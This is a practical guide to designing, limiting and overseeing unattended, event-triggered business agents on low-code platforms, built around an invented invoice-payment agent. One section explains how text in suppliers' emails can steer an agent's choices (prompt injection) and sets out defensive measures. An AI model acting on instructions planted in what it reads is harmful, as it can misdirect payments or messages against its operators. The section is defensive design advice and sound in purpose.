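# Event-triggered business agents on low-code platforms: how to design, limit and oversee agents that act unattended

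## What an event-triggered business agent is and what changes when it runs unattended

An event-triggered business agent is a computer program, built around a large language model, that starts work without being asked when something happens in an organisation's systems. The trigger may be an incoming email, a changed record or a scheduled time. A language model is software trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text, and most people know it from chatbots such as ChatGPT. In an agent, the same kind of model processes the email or changed record and selects a response, which may be a reply to a customer, a new database entry or a message to an employee.

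People who do not program can build these agents on low-code platforms, where they assemble applications and automations mainly by arranging ready-made parts and writing plain-language instructions. Microsoft Copilot Studio, Salesforce Agentforce and ServiceNow are among the best known. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 prominent agent products as of the end of 2025. It classed 13 as business platforms of this sort, 12 as chat applications and five as agents that operate a web browser.

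The person who builds an agent on such a platform is its maker. In *Agents that are persistent*, Moore (2026), a vice president for Copilot Studio at Microsoft, describes a human-resources specialist with no knowledge of workflows or agent design who explains an onboarding process in ordinary words and builds from there with the help of Cowork, another Microsoft tool. Microsoft offered this through its Frontier program in November 2026. The example is a vendor's illustration, and Moore reports no results, but it shows that the tools are meant for someone who knows the business process well and may know little about how software fails.

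Makers do not have to program the link to the accounting system either. They can use connectors, which are ready-made links for reading from and writing to other systems. Microsoft was advertising thousands of them in October 2024. The model does not access these systems directly. Weber (2026), in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, points out that a language model can only produce text. To use a tool, it writes a call, which consists of the tool's name and the values to fill in. The surrounding system holds the passwords, carries out the call and may return the result to the model for a further step. When an agent makes a payment, the platform is therefore carrying it out in response to generated text, and an organisation can set up the platform to refuse it.

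### An invented example

Suppose a company receives 2,000 supplier invoices a month (100 per working day), 600 of them for more than $1,000. Someone in the accounts department has built an agent that reads each invoice as it arrives by email, matches it to a purchase order (the company's record of what it agreed to buy and at what price) and prepares the payment. The example is invented, but the task is ordinary enough that vendors use it too. Microsoft's *New and improved*, a 2026 product update, proposes an accounts-payable agent that reads invoices, matches them to purchase orders, gathers missing information and routes exceptions to a person for approval.

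### One run from start to finish

A run is everything the agent does in response to one event. The May 2026 version of Microsoft's *Event trigger overview* describes how a run proceeds in Copilot Studio, and the invoice agent can follow the same steps.

An event trigger is a rule that starts the agent when something happens in a system. Here, the maker has set the trigger to respond to new mail in the invoice mailbox. Each new email starts the agent automatically, but only after the maker has published it. At 9:14 a supplier's email arrives and the trigger detects it.

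The trigger then sends the agent a payload, a message that contains data about the event and sometimes instructions. When a database row changes, the default text accompanying the data is just "Use content from Body". The invoice agent's payload contains the supplier's email, so an outsider's words go straight to the model.

Next, the model processes the payload together with the maker's standing instructions, which might be to find the purchase order number, check the supplier and amount against the order, prepare payment if they match, and otherwise send the invoice to a colleague. A planning layer that Microsoft calls generative orchestration uses the model to break the job into steps and select a tool for each. According to Microsoft, the agent can select only actions that the maker has defined. If the maker has defined only four, namely looking up a purchase order, opening a supplier's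 record, creating a payment proposal and messaging the accounts team, then no wording in an invoice can make the agent change a supplier's bank details, because it has no tool for that. The agent can still use a permitted action incorrectly, because the model chooses the purchase order, supplier and amount, except where the maker has fixed a value in advance.

The platform carries out each call under a login, which in May 2026 had to be the maker's own, and the agent uses the result to decide the next step. The run ends when no steps remain, but it can also fail before then. Microsoft advises makers to keep a sequence below 15 actions because complex agents can struggle to complete long ones reliably. If an action lacks a working login, the agent messages the user to ask for credentials and cannot continue without them. This is reasonable in a chat, but when no user is present to reply, the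 invoice stays unprocessed.

Other platforms arrange the parts differently. For outside events, Salesforce recommends that the event first start a Flow, Salesforce's conventional automation tool, which then passes the event data to the agent. The agent works out what to do and does it, and the outcome is a notification to someone or a further workflow.

### Between the chatbot and the workflow

A chat agent may use the same model and connectors as an event-triggered agent, but a person starts it, reads its response and types the next request. Staufer and colleagues describe the standard chat products as turn-based, meaning that the agent carries out one set of actions and then waits.

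Classic workflow automation also starts on events, and companies have long run it unattended, but it follows fixed rules that always do the same thing under the same condition, with no language model making decisions. A workflow may branch, but Weber notes that its designer has set the sequence in advance. An invoice workflow might take the number from the purchase-order field, look it up and create a payment if the amounts match. If the supplier had typed the number in the covering email instead, the workflow would set the invoice aside. A model can probably find the number there, which is most of the reason for using one, but the same freedom lets it choose a number that looks right and belongs to another order. A faulty fixed rule also fails the same way each time, so one good test exposes it, whereas a model may handle 40 similar invoices correctly and get the next one wrong.

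Makers combine workflows and agents. Help Net Security's *Microsoft turns Copilot Studio into an AI agent control center* (2026) reported in May that Copilot Studio workflows, which complete tasks "in a deterministic way", could now hand any step to an agent. Microsoft also lets agents call a whole workflow as a tool.

Salesforce sorts agents into five types. Conversational agents answer requests. Proactive agents start on events, data changes or preset conditions. Ambient agents are proactive agents that work continuously in the background of someone's day, often without that person being aware of them. Autonomous agents receive a broad goal, such as finding 50 new sales leads in manufacturing this quarter, and plan how to reach it. Collaborative agents are specialised agents that divide a problem among themselves. The invoice agent is proactive. The types overlap because an agent that starts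 on an event may also plan its own work, which makes it both proactive and autonomous. When judging whether an agent is fit to run, it is better to consider what starts it and how freely it plans as separate questions.

### How agents came to start by themselves

Weber traces the platforms to software for workflow automation, business process management and robotic process automation (scripts that repeat routine computer tasks). Vendors later added blocks that call a language model, at first for modest jobs like summarising a message or routing it to the right employee.

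At an event in London in October 2024, Microsoft announced that makers would be able to build autonomous agents in Copilot Studio that could be triggered without human input or on an hourly, daily, weekly or monthly schedule. The agents in its own examples were less independent than the word "autonomous" suggests. Pets at Home, a British pet-care company, had an agent that compiled cases of possible losses for skilled staff to review. ITPro's *Microsoft expands autonomy of Copilot agents ahead of public preview* describes a demonstration in which an incoming email triggered an agent at the consultancy McKinsey, and the agent passed the matter to a person if it ran into difficulty. Handing a case to a person because the agent cannot or may not settle it is called escalation.

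The public preview followed in November 2024. Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Studio* (2025) describes the change as a move from agents that work "with you" to agents that work "for you", and dates general availability to March 2025. In November 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced "agentic users", agents with their own entry in the company directory, an email address and a Teams account. On October 15, 2026, Moore (2026), in *Delegate shared business processes to agents that are more persistent and proactive*, announced persistent agents for Copilot Studio, which combine triggers with the agent's own account and a memory of the business process. Moore describes them as belonging to the organisation and outlasting any one employee's time in a role. The invoice agent could therefore conveniently keep working after the accountant who built it had left, but it may be unclear who would then understand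 it.

It is hard to say how many agents start on events. Microsoft (2026) reported on November 17 that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents since May in Agent 365, its product for overseeing them. However, that figure includes agents of every kind, and some may rarely run.

### What goes when the person goes

A run is unattended when no person approves or watches the actions before they take effect. Staufer and colleagues found that people on the business platforms configure the triggers, actions and limits by hand, but the agents then often work with no human involvement. They name six products where this is true, including Copilot Studio. They relied on documentation and demonstrations and ran no tests, so the finding describes what the products allow, not how most customers use them.

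Running an agent unattended removes a check that is easy to overlook because nobody designed it as a safeguard. A person who opens a chat and asks for an invoice to be paid has already judged that it should be paid now. A trigger only detects that an event met its conditions. If a supplier resends an invoice as a reminder, or attaches an old one to a question about delivery, an accounts clerk would not ask for payment, but either email would start a run when it reached the mailbox. Unless the agent's instructions or a fixed rule cover such cases, nothing in the run replaces the clerk's judgement.

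Running unattended also removes the human reader. In a chat, a person may notice a wrong answer before acting on it. In an unattended run, the output goes to other software, and Weber observes that intermediate results are inspected only at checkpoints the designer has added. If the model misreads $1,180 as $11,800, the accounting system still receives a valid number, and a form field that accepts any number won't catch the error. A clerk could miss it too, but would have some chance of noticing that the amount is odd.

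People also slow things down, because they make one request at a time and go home. Salesforce treats this as the problem for agents to solve ("Systems are always on, but humans are not"), and it is one for a customer with an urgent fault at midnight. But the slower pace has also limited how far mistakes spread. Microsoft gives the example of a trigger that fires every ten minutes, which produces 144 messages a day, including weekends. If triggers fire too often, the agent may exceed its quota and the platform may throttle the service, but a quota protects computing capacity and doesn't depend on whether the work is right. Suppose the maker of the invoice agent rewords an instruction on Monday morning in a way that causes wrong matches. The error may have affected 100 invoices by Monday evening, about 30 of them above $1,000, and 500 by Friday evening. A clerk with the same misunderstanding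 would probably have asked someone about it after the first few invoices.

### Approving, supervising and reviewing

An organisation can put a person back into an agent's work at different points, and people often use "oversight" for all of them without saying which they mean. With approval before each action, the run stops at an approval gate until someone accepts or rejects what the agent proposes. With supervision, the agent acts while someone watches and can step in. With review afterwards, nobody watches the run, and someone later reads the record and corrects what went wrong.

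The usual academic scale, which Staufer and colleagues adopt, ranks autonomy by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. It is less helpful here because "observer" can cover both an employee who watches the agent and can stop it and one who reads the log the next morning. The employee who is watching can stop a payment before it goes out, but the one who reads the log later has to ask for the money back.

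At the invented company, approving everything would take 100 decisions a day and return much of the work the agent was meant to save. Approving only invoices above $1,000 would take about 30. Supervision requires someone who is actually watching and a control that stops this agent and no other. Such a control is not always available. Of the 30 products in the index, 20 had a documented way to pause or stop the agent. Four had none despite working autonomously, including three business platforms (HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n). On some business platforms, the only choice was to halt every agent or withdraw the agent from service. Review depends on a useful record of what the agent did. According to Microsoft's May 2026 documentation, Copilot Studio keeps a step-by-step record of triggers and reactions, but for many business agents, Staufer and colleagues could not tell from public information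 whether anyone can follow a single run.

The degree of human involvement can also change without anyone choosing it. At the end of 2025, HubSpot Breeze required approval for actions by default when a user created an agent, but agents that started automatically could work in the background without approval. A maker who tests such an agent by hand, approving each step, and then adds a trigger may find that they can only review its actions afterwards.

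## Deciding which steps the model decides and which follow fixed rules

How much approval, supervision and review an agent needs depends largely on how many decisions its maker leaves to the model. The maker can settle most of this before building the agent by listing the steps in the process and trying to turn each one into a fixed rule.

### Sorting the steps

The list should be detailed enough that each step could go wrong by itself. "Check the invoice" is too coarse because it covers both adding up the lines, which takes no judgement, and working out what a supplier means by "balance of the March order", which does. For each step, the maker tries to write a condition and a result using data that a system already holds, such as "if this supplier has already sent an invoice with this number, stop". A step can follow a fixed rule if two clerks with the same data would have to reach the same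 answer. If they would have to read something and form a view, the step needs a model or a person.

Salesforce recommends a similar order of work in an undated decision guide for software architects. The architect first asks whether anyone can specify the whole path in advance. If so, Salesforce advises conventional automation and calls putting an agent in charge of that path an "anti-pattern", a common design that does more harm than good. The architect goes on to consider how many competing outcomes the process must weigh only if part of the path has to be decided during the run. An insurance claim leaves far more to judgement than a price calculation, because the right payout also depends on suspected fraud, company policy and the customer's satisfaction.

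For the invoice agent, the sorting might come out as follows.

| Step | Decided by | The rule, or the reason for using the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Recognise the email as a new invoice | Model | Reminders and delivery questions can look much like new invoices |
| 2. Read the supplier, numbers, lines and total | Model | Every supplier uses a different layout |
| 3. Check the arithmetic | Fixed rule | If the lines plus tax do not equal the total, stop |
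| 4. Find the supplier's record | Fixed rule | If the tax number matches no approved supplier, stop |
| 5. Check for duplicates | Fixed rule | If this supplier has already sent this invoice number, stop |
| 6. Find the purchase order | Fixed rule | If the order does not exist or is closed, stop |
| 7. Compare invoice and order | Fixed rule | If quantity or price differs, block payment and ask for an explanation |
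| 8. Apply the limit | Fixed rule | If the total is above $1,000, ask a person for approval |
| 9. Set the payment date | Fixed rule | Invoice date plus the number of days in the supplier's record |
| 10. Create the payment proposal | Fixed rule | If nothing has stopped the run, create it |
| After a mismatch: explain the difference | Model | The reason may be in a delivery note or an old email |

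An ordinary invoice goes through the ten numbered steps, and the model decides two of them. The last row applies only when the invoice and the order differ. Suppose a supplier has billed for 80 chairs against an order for 100. The model can read the delivery note, find that the other 20 are on back order and note this for a clerk, which may save the clerk some searching. A wrong explanation could mislead the clerk, but it cannot release the payment by itself, because the rule in step 7 blocks it until the clerk has decided.

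A fixed rule can give the wrong result if the model passes it a wrong value. If the model reads invoice number 1047 as 1074, the duplicate check finds nothing and the company may pay twice. The maker can reduce this risk by adding a second comparison, on supplier, amount and date, and by taking values from the company's own records wherever they exist. The payment terms should come from the supplier's record and the agreed price from the purchase order. If the model misreads $1,180 as $118, the invoice falls under the $1,000 limit, but the comparison in step 7 stops it first.

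### An instruction is not a fixed rule

A maker can build a duplicate check into a workflow or write "always check for duplicates" in the agent's instructions, and the two look much the same in a design document. Microsoft blurs the difference in its guidance on autonomous agents. It tells makers to program strict limits, and gives as an example the instruction "only send an email after checking a knowledge source". The model processes that instruction as text, along with the incoming email and its other input, and will probably follow it most of the time. A fixed rule would hold the email back until the check had happened.

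Vivint, a smart-home company, ran into this difference with its customer-service agent. In December 2024, Salesforce announced that Vivint was adopting Agentforce (Salesforce, 2024). Vivint and NeuraFlash, a Salesforce partner, built an agent named AVA, which went live for selected customers in June 2025. Salesforce lists troubleshooting, payments, appointments and shipments among the tasks Agentforce handles for Vivint. Vivint had also clearly instructed Agentforce to send a satisfaction survey after each customer contact, but the agent sometimes didn't send one. The remedy was a fixed trigger that sends the survey after every contact instead of leaving the choice to the model.

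Aaron Holmes and Kevin McLaughlin reported the case in The Information, a technology news site, in December 2025, in a story about Salesforce executives losing some of their trust in language models. The survey never needed a model, because sending it when the contact has ended is a rule that two clerks would apply the same way. The omission is also hard to notice, since customers who receive no survey have no reason to complain and the answers that do come in look normal. The accounts team would have the same trouble noticing if the invoice agent occasionally skipped its duplicate check, because most invoices are not duplicates and the payments would usually be right anyway.

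Other Agentforce customers reportedly found that models began to skip steps when given more than eight instructions. The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models*, which summarises the original article, gives two reasons from Sanjna Parulekar, a senior vice president of product marketing at Salesforce: the models' inherent randomness and their tendency to ignore specific instructions. It also mentions "drift", in which an agent loses focus when users ask distracting questions.

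Salesforce denied that it was retreating. A spokesperson told The Information that the company was being more deliberate about where it used the models. Madhav Thattai, chief operating officer of Salesforce AI, told Morgan in *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* that language models are good at conversation and flexible reasoning, but that their ability to reason consistently can waver as processes become more complex. At Adecco, where agents screen job candidates, the model conducts the conversation, and the underlying workflow has to run exactly as written. Thattai said that "90% consistency is not okay" in financial services or healthcare.

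Both accounts describe Salesforce moving the execution of business processes towards fixed logic, but they disagree about whether to call that a retreat. Salesforce had a commercial reason to reject the word, since Agentforce was on course for more than $500 million in annual sales at the time. But the substance of its reply is more credible because Salesforce is telling customers not to rely on the model alone for steps that must happen every time, even though it profits from selling agents.

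### Combining a workflow with an agent

Most processes have steps of both kinds, so the maker also has to decide whether the workflow or the agent controls their order.

A fixed workflow can call an agent at a single step, as with the "agent node" in Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Microsoft's product roadmap listed the node as launched by October 26 (Microsoft, 2026). According to Microsoft, the maker adds an agent to the workflow, writes its task, optionally names a person the agent can contact for clarification, and then adds the remaining steps. When the agent finishes, the workflow resumes at the next step. The process therefore has a fixed order and a record of its steps, and the model cannot skip later steps.

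In the narrowest version, the model only selects a label. Microsoft's *Workflows*, a training exercise for makers, includes a workflow that starts when an email arrives with "Order Management" in its subject line. A model classifies the email as a quote request, a supplier delay, a customer inquiry or "other", and each label triggers its own branch of automated actions. The model may choose the wrong branch, but it can only choose from these four. Step 1 of the invoice process could work this way.

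An agent node can also leave far more to the model. In another workflow from the same exercise, adding a task to a to-do list starts an agent that finds a free slot and books it. The agent can search the web, make calendar entries and update the task. Microsoft warns that it may choose a slot very early in the morning unless its instructions restrict bookings to between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. Those hours would be easy to write as a condition instead, and a maker who needed them to hold every time could have the agent propose a slot and the workflow check it before making the booking. The tools available to an agent node are therefore worth checking in someone else's workflow.

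The agent can also be in charge and use a workflow as a tool. Microsoft gives the example of a customer-service agent that decides a refund is warranted, then calls a workflow to check it against business rules, reverse the payment and send a confirmation. Microsoft's *Overview of Copilot Studio workflows as tools* points out that the workflow follows the same path every time. The agent can still handle requests that unfold unpredictably. But the model decides whether to call the workflow and which values to give it. If Vivint had left the agent to send the survey by calling a tool, some surveys might well have gone unsent.

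Checks that must come before an action belong in the same flow as the action. Salesforce's *Make Your Flows Agent-Ready*, an undated training unit, recommends many small flows that each complete one task, so that agents can combine them. Applied too literally, this advice would be risky for the invoice agent. If the duplicate check, the limit and the payment proposal were separate flows, the model could call the payment flow without the other two.

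Salesforce's other recommendations carry over more easily. A flow should return only the fields the agent needs, because an agent tends to use whatever data it receives. It should also return a specific error message when it fails, since the agent may otherwise apologise vaguely or present unrelated data. Makers of invoice agents also need to know that a flow cannot pass a "currency" value back to an agent. If a flow is set up to return one, the agent can no longer handle any of that flow's outputs.

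Salesforce also lets makers script an Agentforce agent's workflow, business rules and conversational logic in a language called Agent Script, and calls the result "guided determinism". The maker defines a graph of permitted states, which for an invoice might be "read", "matched", "awaiting approval" and "ready to pay". The model reasons about which state to move to next, but it can only follow the connections in the graph, and fixed nodes make the changes to data. Fallback nodes handle failed reasoning and timeouts. The script can also block an irreversible action until it is approved, regardless of the model's output.

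Salesforce's decision guide recommends Agent Script for processes with competing goals and for regulated industries that need to audit every execution in full. Salesforce also acknowledges that Agent Script has more overhead than simpler automation and takes expertise to monitor, because someone has to follow both the path through the graph and the model's own logs. A business employee building a first agent may find a workflow with one agent node much easier to understand six months later.

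A fixed workflow that calls an agent to read the invoice and explain mismatches is probably the best choice for the invented company, because the order of the steps never changes. Salesforce would point this customer to a separate product, Agentforce Operations, which it recommends for matching large volumes of documents when there are variances and partial matches to reason about. But if half of the 100 daily invoices failed to match and each of those needed a different search through emails and delivery notes, it would make more sense to put the agent in charge and give it a fixed payment workflow as a tool.

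### How errors add up over a run

A run succeeds only if every step succeeds, so it can be much less reliable than any single step. If each of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the whole run succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. For ten steps at 99%, this is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%.

If the model decided all ten steps of the invoice process with 99% accuracy on each, about ten of the day's 100 invoices would contain an error. If it decided only the two reading steps and the eight rules worked as written, about two invoices would contain an error, since 0.99² is about 98%. The 99% is an assumption, and a company has to test its own agent to find the real rate.

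Errors are rarely quite independent. A bad scan can cause errors in the supplier's name, the order number and the total, so failures cluster in fewer runs and more runs succeed. If the same one invoice in 100 causes all ten steps to fail, 99% of runs succeed. If no two failures ever fall in the same run, the ten error rates of 1% add up and 90% of runs succeed. The figure for independent errors is therefore close to the worst case, as long as each step really is 99% reliable on the invoices that arrive.

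That last condition is the most likely to fail. A maker may measure 99% accuracy on tidy documents from five familiar suppliers, but the agent may then receive photographs of crumpled paper. One cause can also produce errors across many runs. If a large supplier changes its layout, the agent may misread every invoice from that supplier until someone notices. An average of 90% over a month could come from a few errors every day or from three very bad days, and the accounts team would need to handle these cases very differently.

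The formula also counts all failed runs equally. If the arithmetic check catches a misread total, the run stops and a clerk spends a few minutes on it, but the company may pay twice if nothing catches a misread invoice number. A well-placed rule may therefore prevent most of the expensive mistakes without changing the proportion of completed runs.

In May 2026, Microsoft advised calling fewer than 15 actions in sequence, which fits this arithmetic, although Microsoft gives no error rates to support the number. If each action succeeds 99% of the time, a sequence of 14 would succeed only about 87% of the time, so a sequence of fewer than 15 is not necessarily safe. If an agent still does not call the expected action, or repeatedly fails to use a connector, Microsoft suggests building a fixed flow that does the job and giving it to the agent as an action. The model then has to get only one choice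 right instead of several.

### The case for letting the model replan

Fixed rules have drawbacks that this arithmetic does not include. A rule covers only the situations its author foresaw. Microsoft argues in its workflow guidance that it is nearly impossible to anticipate every input format, edge case and decision, and that a workflow cannot continue when something unexpected happens. Salesforce advises starting with rules but concedes that conventional automation requires extensive preparation to structure data.

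Rules also need upkeep. The invoice workflow may start with eight rules, but the company will soon want exceptions for credit notes, foreign currencies, partial deliveries and suppliers who put two orders on one invoice. After two years there could be 40, and whoever changes one may not know which others depend on it. Strict rules can also stop too many invoices, for example by sending 20 of the 100 daily invoices to a clerk because of harmless differences in format.

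Microsoft's newer harness for Copilot Studio is meant for such cases. A harness is the software between the agent that a maker designs and the model that does the reasoning (Pentyala, 2026, *Copilot Studio harnesses*). It determines when to call the model, what to send it and which tool to run next. Microsoft made the newer harness generally available in Copilot Studio on August 3, 2026, as the GitHub Copilot harness, and has since renamed it the Microsoft Copilot harness. An agent on this harness receives a goal, breaks it into steps, and retries or looks for another path when a step fails. Copilot Studio's standard harness is for agents that follow rules and topics (conversation paths written by the maker). A third harness extends Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, an assistant for employees.

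Microsoft's accounts-payable agent is an example of what the new harness is for. If an invoice arrives without an order number, a fixed workflow would stop. An agent that can replan might search open orders by supplier and amount, look through earlier emails and finally write to the supplier, and it could probably settle many of these cases without a clerk. The same persistence is dangerous when the agent makes payments. If the accounting system creates a payment but the confirmation goes missing, an agent that keeps trying to reach its goal may create the payment again. Salesforce recommends explicit limits on retries, mainly to control costs. For payments, the duplicate check also has to run immediately before each attempt.

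Replanning also costs money. Overfield, in *Copilot Studio’s New Harness Plans Its Own Steps*, says the new harness is both powerful and expensive because it plans its own steps instead of following the maker's. According to Pentyala, makers use paid credits as soon as they start building on it, including when they test, while charges on the standard harness start after publication. When the credits run out, the agent stops responding, and if it runs unattended, invoices pile up in the mailbox until someone checks.

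The choice of harness determines less about which steps the model decides than the product descriptions imply. In May 2026, before the new harness was generally available, event triggers in Copilot Studio already required generative orchestration, so a maker who chooses the standard harness for its predictability may still have a model choosing the steps. In a post of November 7, 2026, Microsoft described the standard harness as built for conversation, with control returning to the user as soon as a step needs input, which is awkward if there is no user. Microsoft notes that agents on the new harness can still call fixed workflows as tools, so a maker can let the model investigate a missing order number while a fixed workflow handles the payment.

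Better models weaken the argument from compounding errors. If each step succeeded 99.9% of the time, all ten would succeed in about 99% of runs, and the invoice agent would have one faulty run a day instead of ten. The company could then reasonably let the model do more of the work on mismatches. It would still have little reason to give the model the duplicate check, since a rule does that in milliseconds at almost no cost, and anyone in the accounts department can read the rule to see what it will do.

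Makers should decide which steps to leave to the model and which to govern with fixed rules before they open the software. Licensing School's *Copilot Studio Licensing Guide* (2026) reported in August that Copilot Studio selects the new harness by default when someone creates an agent, and Pentyala warns that an agent cannot move between the new harness and the standard one. A maker who accepts the default and later wants the standard harness must rebuild the agent.

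## Setting the trigger and controlling what reaches the agent

After deciding which steps to leave to the model, the maker has to decide which cases reach it. This means choosing the event that starts a run, the filter that limits which events qualify, the contents of the payload and how often the trigger may fire.

### Choosing the event

In May 2026, Microsoft's list of triggers for Copilot Studio included a new, changed or deleted row in Dataverse (Microsoft's business database), a new item in a SharePoint list, a new file in OneDrive, a completed task in Planner and a set interval ("recurrence"). Makers may not have all of these, because administrators can block triggers and, according to Microsoft's *Add an event trigger*, makers can only use events in systems their own account can access. ServiceNow has a similar range. In January 2026, a ServiceNow employee who posts as TJL on the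 company's community site listed triggers for new records, updated records, schedules and inbound email.

According to ServiceNow's *Add a trigger to an AI agent* (2026), updated on September 10, the email trigger works only for emails in the platform's table of replies, and a new email cannot start an agent. To run the invoice agent on ServiceNow, a company would have to let each incoming email create a record and set the trigger on that record.

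The event should be as close as possible to the moment when the work is due. "A new email arrives" is a loose match for the invoice agent because the mailbox also receives reminders, delivery questions and advertising. If a clerk or a scanning service already saves invoices to a folder, "a new file appears" is a closer match. "A record changes" is also a loose match, because even correcting a supplier's phone number sets it off. A recurrence trigger runs on a schedule, so the agent has to check whether there is any work. It suits jobs that span many records, such as TJL's example of an agent that searches incident reports for a sudden cluster of complaints about the company's VPN.

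In older Copilot Studio agents, the trigger is part of the agent. *Copilot Studio's New Harness*, a blog post from August 2026, reports that makers using the new editor build a workflow around the trigger and add the agent as a step inside it. This takes more work for a simple agent, but it gives the maker an obvious place to put fixed rules between the event and the model.

### Filtering events

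A filter is a condition that an event must meet before it starts a run. These triggers run on Power Automate, Microsoft's automation tool. Microsoft's undated guide *Customize your triggers with conditions* describes a flow for approved invoices. If 1,000 invoice emails arrive and only 50 are for approved invoices, a condition on the trigger produces 50 runs. If the maker puts the condition inside the flow instead, the flow starts 1,000 times and stops early in 950 of those runs, and every start counts towards the company's limits.

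Events that fail a trigger condition leave no run history, so a filter that is too narrow loses work without anyone noticing. The order-management workflow in Microsoft's training exercise responds only to emails with "Order Management" in the subject line, and Microsoft warns makers that they will think it is broken if they forget this when testing. A supplier emailing the invoice agent would have no such warning. If the agent required the word "invoice" in the subject line, it would miss "Bill for March" and emails with subject lines in other languages.

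For the invoice agent, it would be safer to filter only on the mailbox and the presence of an attachment, and let the model identify invoices in its first step. The maker can also add a fixed rule that compares the mailbox with the recorded runs each evening and lists any emails that did not start a run. If 112 emails produced 100 runs, a clerk can check the other 12 in a minute or two.

In September 2026, ServiceNow required at least one condition on every trigger. That prevents an empty filter, but a condition like "the record is active" satisfies the requirement and excludes very few records.

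### Deciding what the payload contains

By default, the payload may contain the whole email or record. In Microsoft's *Mission 10*, an undated exercise in building a help-desk agent, the maker replaces the full body in the payload with six fields: the sender's name and email address, and the ticket's title, description, priority and number. The model then receives less irrelevant material, although the title and description are still free text that the sender wrote.

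The invoice agent's payload could be even smaller, containing only the email's ID, the sender's address, the arrival time and a link to the attachment. The link also helps keep the payload under the size limit, which Microsoft's undated list of limits gives as 5 MB for connectors on its public cloud plans. A few scanned pages can exceed that.

A payload can also contain instructions. Microsoft recommends this for agents with several triggers, so that each event arrives with its own directions, but warns that payload instructions that conflict with the agent's general instructions can cause errors or unexpected results. A maker could easily introduce such a conflict by copying from the help-desk exercise, whose payload includes the line "Do not wait for any user input. Work completely autonomously." In the invoice agent, that line would conflict with the general instruction to send unclear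 invoices to a colleague, and the model might resolve the conflict differently from one invoice to the next.

The conflict is also hard to spot because the maker edits the general instructions in Copilot Studio and the payload in Power Automate, so a colleague who revises one may never open the other. A sensible division is to put rules that apply to every run in the general instructions and use the payload only for what is specific to the event. The invoice agent has one trigger, so its payload needs no instructions.

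### When outsiders write part of the message

The model receives the payload's instructions and data together in one message. Some of that data comes from people outside the company, and a language model cannot reliably distinguish instructions it should follow from text it should only read. Text in an email or attachment may therefore make the agent do something its maker did not intend. Security specialists call this prompt injection when it is deliberate, but it can also happen by accident, for example when a supplier's covering note contains directions meant for a clerk.

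Only the maker can extend the list of actions available to an agent, but the agent's choice among them depends on everything the model has read. Microsoft's statement that "Agents only act based on their author's design and instructions" is therefore true of the list but too strong as a description of how the agent chooses. Telling the agent to ignore instructions in emails probably helps, but that instruction can fail like any other.

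The more reliable defences limit what incoming text can affect. A narrow filter means fewer strangers can send text to the model. The invoice agent could accept mail only from addresses in the supplier records and send the rest to a clerk, although a known address does not prove who wrote the message.

Structured fields reduce how much of the text reaches later steps. The model has to read the invoice, but it can be limited to returning a supplier number, an invoice number, a date and a set of amounts. A fixed rule rejects any amount that isn't a number, and the later steps never receive the supplier's sentences. The four labels in the order-management workflow limit what a misleading email can do in the same way.

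Finally, an outsider's text should never lead to a consequential action without a check that the text cannot influence. For a payment, this check is the comparison with the purchase order. Bank details should come from the supplier's record, never from the invoice. Messages need the same care because they can include data from the payload. In the help-desk exercise, the model fills in the recipient's address. If the invoice agent writes to suppliers, a fixed rule should take the address from the supplier's record instead.

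A claim in a supplier's email can mislead the clerk as well, because the model's explanation of why an invoice and an order differ may repeat it. The clerk should see the figures from both documents beside that explanation.

### How often the trigger fires, and what it costs

A recurrence trigger set to ten minutes fires 4,320 times in 30 days, and Microsoft bills each one. Microsoft's undated rate table lists an agent action at five Copilot Credits and counts a trigger as an action. At the pay-as-you-go price of $0.01 a credit in Microsoft's August 2026 licensing guide (Microsoft, 2026), the triggers alone cost $216. If each run also calls four actions, it uses 25 credits, and the total for the month is $1,080. A reasoning model adds about ten credits per response. These rates apply to the standard harness, and Microsoft lists charges for the newer one in a separate guide.

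Much of this money would be wasted on runs outside office hours, when few invoices arrive. The invoice company has 20 working days a month, and the trigger fires 48 times in an eight-hour day, so 3,360 of the 4,320 runs fall outside those hours. An event trigger would instead start one run for each of the 2,000 invoices, at a cost of about $500 if each run uses 25 credits.

If the company has to use a schedule, a fixed rule can check for new invoices first and call the agent only when it finds some. Microsoft charges 13 credits per 100 actions in an agent flow, so 4,320 checks of three actions each would cost about $17.

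Adding a trigger to an agent brings charges that companies already paying for Microsoft 365 Copilot may not expect. Microsoft explains in its licensing training material that licensed employees can use an agent in internal channels without consuming credits, but an agent that runs autonomously does consume them.

Prepaid credits limit the bill, but running out of them can stop the agents. Microsoft sells credits in packs of 25,000 for $200 a month, so two packs would exactly cover the 2,000 invoices at 25 credits each. Microsoft disables custom agents once an organisation has used 125% of its prepaid capacity. Here that is 62,500 credits, which 500 unnecessary runs on top of the invoices would reach. Agents in other environments (separate workspaces on the platform) stop too if they draw on the same pool. Agents in an environment with its own allocation can keep running until they have used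 it, which is a good reason to give an important agent's environment its own.

### The same event delivered twice

Systems that pass events to each other often resend an event when they receive no confirmation, because a repeated event usually does less harm than a lost one. A maker can also create duplicates by accident. TJL warns against combining an inbound email trigger with a record trigger, because an email that creates a record may fire both. The duplicate may be hard to notice. ServiceNow's *Add a trigger to an agentic workflow* (2026) notes that users see only one notification when several triggers with notifications use the same table.

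The remedy is to identify each event by a unique key. For an email, this can be the ID that the mail system assigns. Each run first writes the key to a table that rejects duplicate keys, and the run ends if the key is rejected.

Suppose invoice 1047, for $640, arrives and the trigger delivers the event twice. The invoice is below the $1,000 limit, so nobody has to approve it.

| Time | Without a unique key | With a unique key |
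|---|---|---|
| 9:14:00 | Run A starts | Run A starts and stores the email's key |
| 9:14:20 | Run B starts | Run B starts, the table refuses the key, and the run ends |
| 9:14:30 | Run A looks for an earlier invoice 1047 and finds none | Run A looks for an earlier invoice 1047 and finds none |
| 9:14:50 | Run B looks too and finds none, because run A has not saved anything yet | |
| 9:15:10 | Run A creates a payment proposal for $640 | Run A creates a payment proposal for $640 |
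| 9:15:30 | Run B creates another for $640 | |
| Result | The company pays $1,280 | The company pays $640 |

Both runs in the middle column carried out the duplicate check correctly. The check still failed because one run looked for the invoice before the other had saved its payment. The table in the right-hand column checks for the invoice and saves the payment in a single operation, so another run can't check in between.

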